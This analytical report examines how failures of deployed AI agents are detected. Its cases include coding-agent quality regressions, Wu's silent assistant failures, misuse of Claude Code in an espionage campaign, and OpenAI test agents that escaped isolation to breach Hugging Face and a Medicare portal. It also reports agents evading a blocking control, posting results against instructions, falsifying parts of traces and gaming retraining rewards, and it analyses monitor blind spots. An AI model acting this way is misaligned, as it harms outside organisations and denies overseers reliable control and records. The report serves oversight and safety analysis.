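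Cost was probably not the main obstacle to finding the 3% drop earlier. If the figure means three percentage points, and results vary as much as Bjarnason and colleagues found, a team needs to test each version about four times on a set of 500 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. That is about 4,000 task runs in total. Testing the removal of 20 lines separately against one unchanged version would take about 42,000 runs, which is expensive but feasible for a large developer.

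Knowing which evaluations to run and which results to believe is harder. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations were in the broader set. If a team runs 20 independent evaluations, and each has a 5% chance of showing a drop that isn't real, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a false drop (1 − 0.95²⁰). A team that rejected any change with at least one bad result would therefore reject most of its harmless changes. In this case, the drop appeared on two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

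The objection therefore holds for this failure if complaints are compared with the best tests Anthropic could have run. But the company had already spent weeks testing and felt confident in the result, so it probably would not have looked further without complaints. It has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to add a waiting period and a gradual rollout for any change that might reduce intelligence.

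The same drop would have been hard to detect with small outside tests. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker that gives the agent 50 coding tasks a day. If the agent solves about half of them, one day's result has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. Combining results from the four days the instruction was live would reduce the margin to about seven points, still too wide to detect the drop reliably.

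### Noticing a fault and finding its cause

Some customers had cancelled their subscriptions by late April, and Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response. They were right that the agent had got worse, but they often couldn't tell why. One theory was that a February change, which hid the model's reasoning from the screen, had caused the decline. A member of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that this change affected only the interface, not the reasoning.

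Detailed records narrowed the search for the cause. InfoQ describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching the code first to editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. A comparison over time can't fully separate changes in the agent from changes in the work people gave it, but engineers can learn much more from it than from a thumbs-down. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback from within Claude Code or posted specific, reproducible examples made the fixes possible.

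Users can also misjudge whether a fix worked. InfoQ reports that one Reddit user found the brevity instructions still in place after Anthropic announced their removal. The user wrote a script to counteract five suspected problems, and the agent's work improved. InfoQ says this confirms Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script addressed all five at once, so the improvement doesn't show which problem mattered.

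### A hundred-day fault in Codex

Similar complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the Codex team's own use nor its main product metrics gave any immediate sign of a problem. The team still assigned engineers to investigate the complaints full-time for a week. It also moved all staff to the same setup as customers and changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had handled it.

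The team found several small causes and no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse in evaluations and in a statistical analysis of hourly user retention, so the team removed it. The agent became less accurate when it repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space. Another bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence, which Tibo estimates affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also connecting more tools to Codex over time, so some of the decline may have come from more complicated setups.

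The investigation missed at least one fault that was live at the time. According to johnzfitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a release on 1 October 2025 added a security step that deleted certain settings before Codex started. On some machines, programs that Codex ran could then no longer find fast mathematical libraries and silently used slower ones. One test calculation took about 2.71 seconds instead of 0.239. Johnzfitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI accepted a fix the next day, 100 days after the faulty release.

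OpenAI's October evaluations covered every version of Codex from 0.40 onwards, including the faulty 0.43, and Tibo reports no loss of performance from them. The test machines presumably didn't depend on the deleted settings. Response times improved overall, but an average could easily hide a large slowdown for a small group. The developer's account partly showcases personal skill, although OpenAI's release notes also credit the investigation. Offline tests, product metrics and a dedicated search all missed the failure, though a single test machine with the right libraries could have exposed it.

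In July 2026, users reported a more destructive fault that affected safety as well as quality. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said there had been a handful of reports of GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleting files (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most often, the model had tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining the variable that points to the user's home folder, and then deleted the home folder by mistake. This usually happened when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox.

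### Twenty-two silent failures in one assistant

The Anthropic and Codex cases became public because many users complained. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents failures in a personal-assistant system whose one human operator, Wu, was also its user. The system had run since March 2026 and had about 40 scheduled jobs, which gathered information, maintained notes and sent messages. It had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks, which automatically test whether the system obeys its operator's rules. Wu's observer, described earlier, monitors the same system.

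Wu recorded 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026, which went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent wrote notes to a file called HEARTBEAT.md, a name the surrounding software happened to use for a control file. The notes switched on a mode in which the model answers with a short code if nothing needs attention. Another component removed that code from outgoing messages, so the user received no replies even though every component was working as designed. Wu fixed the problem by preventing the agent from writing to files with special meanings.

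The 60-day case concerned backups to an external disk. The operating system was blocking access by scheduled jobs, including the diagnostic tools Wu used to look for the cause. Those tools returned nothing, which the system recorded as normal. Wu ruled out six explanations before finding the blocked access in the operating system's log. The tools now record denied access separately from an empty result.

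A person found roughly 70% of the failures by reading the output. The rest were found by running the software on the real machine and by the system's checks on itself, but Wu gives no percentages for these. Wu spent 30 minutes each week reading the output as a user would, without writing any code, and found problems such as a digest that looked shallow or an analysis that hadn't arrived. Few operators read their agent's output so attentively, so the share of failures that people find may well be lower elsewhere.

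Wu also audited the first 15 incidents and found that the governance checks in place beforehand would have fully prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. For 12 of the incidents, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. Checks added afterwards could at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring.

Wu's choice of incidents makes automated checks look worse than they were. An incident qualified only if it reached production, went through a period when all automated indicators stayed green, and ended with a full written analysis. If a system had 200 faults and its checks promptly caught 178, the other 22 would enter the study, and the checks would seem to have caught nothing even though they had caught 89% of all faults. The 70% figure has a similar bias, since failures that automated indicators miss are most likely to be found by people. Wu acknowledges that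 the selection affects the unit test results.

The 87% is Wu's judgement of what the new checks would do, made with the Claude model that had helped build the system. The record of actual recurrences is limited but useful. Wu once fixed a missing line of code in one place, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same omission in eight others. After Wu turned a lesson into an automatic scan of all the code, that kind of fault did not return before the study ended on 11 June, though some of the scans had been running for only a few weeks.

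Checks can also stop working without anyone noticing. Wu found that 67 checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time. Wu discovered the problem after deliberately breaking a rule to test a new check, which didn't fail.

### Faults that monitors found first

A database of incidents gives a better idea of how often monitors detect a fault before people do. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Automated monitors reported the other 61.7% of generative-AI incidents, which is very different from Wu's result. One reason the study gives for the gap between the two kinds of service is that 45.9% of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview. Many also used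 monitors adapted from other kinds of cloud service.

These figures probably overstate how well monitors detect poor work by an agent. Cloud incidents include outages and slow responses, which produce clear signals. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* notes that users often report invalid model outputs. Of the incidents that monitors reported, 11.0% were false alarms, compared with 6.6% of those that people reported.

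It is hard to find detailed public accounts of a monitor detecting an agent's quality failure before users did. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, describes alerts designed to do this. It treats any unknown tool error as a bug and triggers an alert when a tool's rate of unknown errors passes a fixed limit. Other errors may be normal, such as a search that times out in a very large project, so Cursor compares their rate with a separate baseline for each tool and model. These alerts should work well for broken tools, but they would be much less likely to catch an agent that forgets its reasoning while still making valid tool calls.

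Even when a monitor registers a quality failure, people may learn of it too late. In *I Was Running Broken AI for 5 Days*, timetobuildbob describes checking the automated quality grades of sessions that had used Claude Code while Anthropic's April instruction about brevity was in effect. The check came after Anthropic had explained the instruction. The grades showed signs of the problem, but no alert was attached to them. A dip in a chart is easier to see once someone knows when to look, so this doesn't show that an alert would have worked without raising many false alarms.

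Training a model on live measurements can also encourage failures. Cursor retrains its Composer model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. According to a summary on daily.dev, users kept more of the agent's edits and sent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, but the model also learned to make broken tool calls to avoid negative scores and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. It is unclear from the summary whether monitors, staff or users first noticed these behaviors.

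### Why published cases are a selected sample

A company has little reason to publish a postmortem about a fault that its monitors caught within an hour, and much more reason after weeks of public complaints. Suppose a company has 100 faults in production in a year, and monitors are first to find 80 of them and users are first to find the other 20. If the company publishes postmortems on ten of the faults that users found and one of the faults that monitors found, users will have found 91% of the published faults (10 of 11) but only 20% of all faults.

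Published failures leave out the faults that offline testing caught. If a shop's tests show that a new version of its agent refunds gift-card orders incorrectly, an engineer fixes it before release and customers never hear about it. We therefore can't use published failures to estimate what share of faults testing misses. They also exclude failures that nobody has found or that companies have kept private.

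Most of the detailed cases in this section involve coding agents, whose users can often inspect the work, measure it and explain what went wrong. Customers of an LLM insurance agent may be unable to do any of this, so its mistakes can take much longer to discover.

Companies also choose how to describe their own failures. Anthropic says it made the change behind its March bug to reduce waiting times, but InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspected the company's real aim was to cut costs. Outsiders can check some details, such as release dates and changes in public code, but usually not which warnings staff saw or which tests they decided not to run.

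Operators can avoid much of this selection in their own records by logging every fault they find, including those caught before release, and recording when each began and who or what found it. The log would still omit unnoticed faults, so operators would also need random audits to estimate how many there were.

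## Safety failures found after release

Users of coding agents complained when the agents got worse, but a person whose data an agent has copied may not know that the agent exists, so someone else has to notice. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show who noticed and how long it took. In two of them, the developer was still testing the agents, so those two are evidence about how well organisations detect failures, but not about whether live use reveals what testing misses.

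### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work unattended for very long periods. OpenAI at first allowed only limited, monitored use inside the company. That use counts as production here because the model could affect real systems, even though no customer had access to it.

The model behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. It once published its results on a public website despite instructions to post them only on the company's internal chat. In another case, it kept trying to obtain other systems' private solutions after a control had blocked it.

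Live use may not have been the only way to reveal this behaviour. OpenAI places the unauthorised post in an internal evaluation, so its account mixes live use with testing. The model also took an hour to get past the restriction, so a test lasting longer than that might have found the behaviour.

OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained this model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trace so far and can pause a run and alert the user. Finally, it replayed past situations with the new safeguards on, and restored limited access.

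When the monitor pauses a run, the user can dismiss the alarm as false and continue. This avoids long interruptions but leaves the decision to the person who wants the work finished, and most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command.

The replay is the main evidence that the safeguards work. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and it judged all the misses to be low-severity. However, it replayed only a "small set" of situations and published no detection rates. If the set had contained 20 serious cases and the safeguards had caught them all, the true miss rate for such cases could still be as high as about 14% (the 95% upper limit). OpenAI also notes that a replayed run may not repeat the original behaviour, so a run may produce no alerts simply because the model acted differently.

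The severity ratings are also open to question. One of the misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. It did no harm because it timed out before it ran, but the monitor could also miss a similar command that succeeds.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports the misuse of Claude Code, an agent already in production. A group that Anthropic describes as sponsored by the Chinese state used it to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The agent did what these users wanted, so they had no reason to complain about it.

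Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and attributes the detection to how long the attack lasted. It began investigating immediately. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic doesn't say when in those ten days it made the first ban. It says in its announcement that it first detected "suspicious activity" and only later established what it was, so it probably spent some of that time working out how serious the problem was.

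Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so the full delay before detection is unknown. It acknowledges that the attackers avoided notice long enough to launch the campaign. Banning their accounts couldn't undo the break-ins. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to victims' systems to other teams, who could presumably continue without Claude.

This case is good evidence that some failures can only be found by monitoring live use. No test before release could have revealed which customers would use the model for a cyberattack or whom they would target, although Anthropic's evaluations had already shown that models' ability to help with such attacks was growing quickly. Anthropic has since improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and begun work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier.

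### The attack on Hugging Face

On the weekend of 11 July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own monitoring discovered the attack. Language models sorted through its security data, and a connection between several signals showed that something was wrong. When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it didn't know whose model was responsible.

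OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards it uses in production. It had meant to isolate the agents, but they communicated with each other, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face while trying to pass the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report show that the company had noticed warning signs well before the attack.

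| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to a test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
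| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after a shared service failed | Staff took the service offline and made repairs, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving access credentials | Staff stopped the tests and, the next day, linked them to Hugging Face |

The alert on 27 June was correct, and staff traced it to the right test, but they let the test continue. A more sensitive monitor would not have fixed that. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

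After Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in, OpenAI did not immediately suspect its own agents. According to the technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, the two companies compared stolen credentials and found that they were probably investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had not known whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI had not recognised the victim even though it had the agents' records.

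Stopping the agents completely took even longer. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It instead ran an open-weight model on its own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. It also improved its alerts so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

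### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records of past tests and training runs for similar incidents. It found that in June an agent researching medical spending had gained unauthorised access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI said that this happened during the evaluation of an unreleased model, so this agent was also in testing.

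Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later, but waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the fault on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the breach.

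Immediate detection would have removed at most 54 of those 88 days, because the other 34 passed after OpenAI had recognised the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He said the company had learned to notify people even when its information was incomplete.

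The agency's own systems did not detect the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

OpenAI had the evidence in its records, but nobody had looked for it. By the time of the hearing, the company was spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, and had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. An operator that keeps traces but doesn't read them can't stop a failure, though it may be able to reconstruct it months later.

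OpenAI now monitors models in training as they run, and an alarm sounds if they use the internet in a way they shouldn't. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon says this let the company alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. It is unclear whether the 48 hours began with the hack or with its discovery. Either way, this would be much faster than the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email, though the alarm did not prevent the hack.

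### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Status of the agent | Who noticed first | Detection delay | What remained after the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model | Limited internal use and an internal evaluation | OpenAI, by a method it doesn't specify | Not published | Other people had already used the results it posted |
| Espionage campaign | Production | Anthropic | Unknown | Attackers may still have had stolen data and access |
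| Hugging Face | Testing | Hugging Face's monitors | At most five days for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI | The agents had copied private data and code |
| Medicare portal | Testing | OpenAI, in a search of old records | Up to 54 days for OpenAI, 84 for the agency | The agent had read non-public files |

The two delays in the Medicare case differ because OpenAI could stop its agent but only the agency could close the portal. An operator should therefore measure detection delay separately for each person or organisation that may need to act.

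How quickly a monitor must raise an alarm depends on how quickly the harm grows. OpenAI reports that its agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several parts. A monitor that took a day to raise an alarm would have been too slow to prevent this.

Hugging Face could repair much of the damage by replacing credentials and rebuilding servers, but it couldn't delete the agents' copies of its private data. Even a harmless disclosure can be hard to reverse. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its long-running model had posted, but participants in the same public competition had already seen them, and six later record-setting entries cite the post.

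In the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, monitoring was too slow or absent when the agents went wrong, which weakens the claim that monitoring will catch what testing misses. The cases also show that a test can cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents from their own pre-deployment testing.

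These cases probably overstate how often the same models would attack outside systems when customers use them. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in production could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. Operators therefore need to check that these safeguards are switched on wherever agents run.

### What an absence of alerts means

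On 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, it published its account of the long-running model. The company wrote that it had observed no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. That may well be true of the use it was describing, but the Medicare breach was already a month old and OpenAI hadn't yet found it. The statement would have misled anyone who took it as evidence about all of the company's agents.

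An operator may see no alerts because nothing went wrong, because the monitor missed a failure or did not cover the runs where it happened, or because someone dismissed the alert. A lack of alerts is more reassuring when a real failure was more likely to cause an alert that people took seriously.

Suppose that p is the probability that an agent causes a serious failure in a given month, and d is the probability that such a failure leads to an alert that someone takes seriously. If there are no false alarms, a month can pass without an alert in two ways. Either no failure occurs, with probability 1 − p, or one occurs and goes unnoticed, with probability p(1 − d). Together these come to 1 − pd, so after a month without alerts, the probability that there was a failure is

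p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 20% and d is 90%, a month without alerts reduces the probability of a failure from 20% to about 2%. The probability falls only to 11% if d is 50%, and stays at 20% if d is zero.

If monitors cover 60% of runs and catch 90% of the failures in those runs, and staff respond properly to 80% of the resulting alerts, the chance that a failure is both caught and properly handled is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 43%. A month without alerts then lowers the probability of a failure only from 20% to about 12%.

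OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning in most of its internal coding work, but not in the tests behind the Hugging Face attack. The lack of alerts from this monitoring was therefore no evidence about the tests. On 27 June a different tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff's decision meant the alert had little effect.

An organisation can learn more by searching its records for a specific kind of failure than by waiting for an alert. Anthropic searched for incidents like OpenAI's breaches of government websites. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian hearing that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found none. But that number doesn't show what share of such breaches the search would have recognised. Anthropic could estimate the share by checking whether the same search finds incidents it already knows about, including some that nobody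 used to design the search.

### Checking developers' own accounts

As with the quality failures, most of the evidence comes from companies describing their own mistakes, which they have reasons to present favourably. OpenAI's two accounts of the Hugging Face attack, published on the same day, differ on responsibility. The company writes in its summary that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in its technical report only that they "could have".

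The Hugging Face attack received the most outside scrutiny. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff from METR (a group that evaluates AI models) and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed about 1,300 traces and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions, but also notes that many already had the answer and were worried about how the test would be scored. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly meant to find out how the automatic scorer worked. A monitor that looked only for stolen answers might have missed the attack's main purpose.

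METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the traces it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from what the agents altered. Whether they are separate matters because a monitor can't reliably judge an agent's actions from a record that the agent can change.

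The outside review had serious limits, which METR discloses. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. METR says the period began on 26 June, but that nearly all the traces it read dated from 7 July or later.

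OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. METR accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that it considered whether the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. METR also had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", because there was so much material to analyse.

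Organisations that suffer an attack may have their own reasons to control what the public learns. The Medicare documents show that the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The documents are still a valuable check on OpenAI's account because they record when its email arrived and how officials responded. The espionage case has no comparable public record. Anthropic doesn't name the victims, so outsiders can't easily compare its dates with the victims' own.

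OpenAI's most important claim about monitoring is that its current system for reading models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and METR did not check the claims in the company's report. OpenAI had also improved the system using what it learned from the attack. An outside team could run the June version on traces from before the attack, mixed with ordinary ones, and count the failures it caught and its false alarms.
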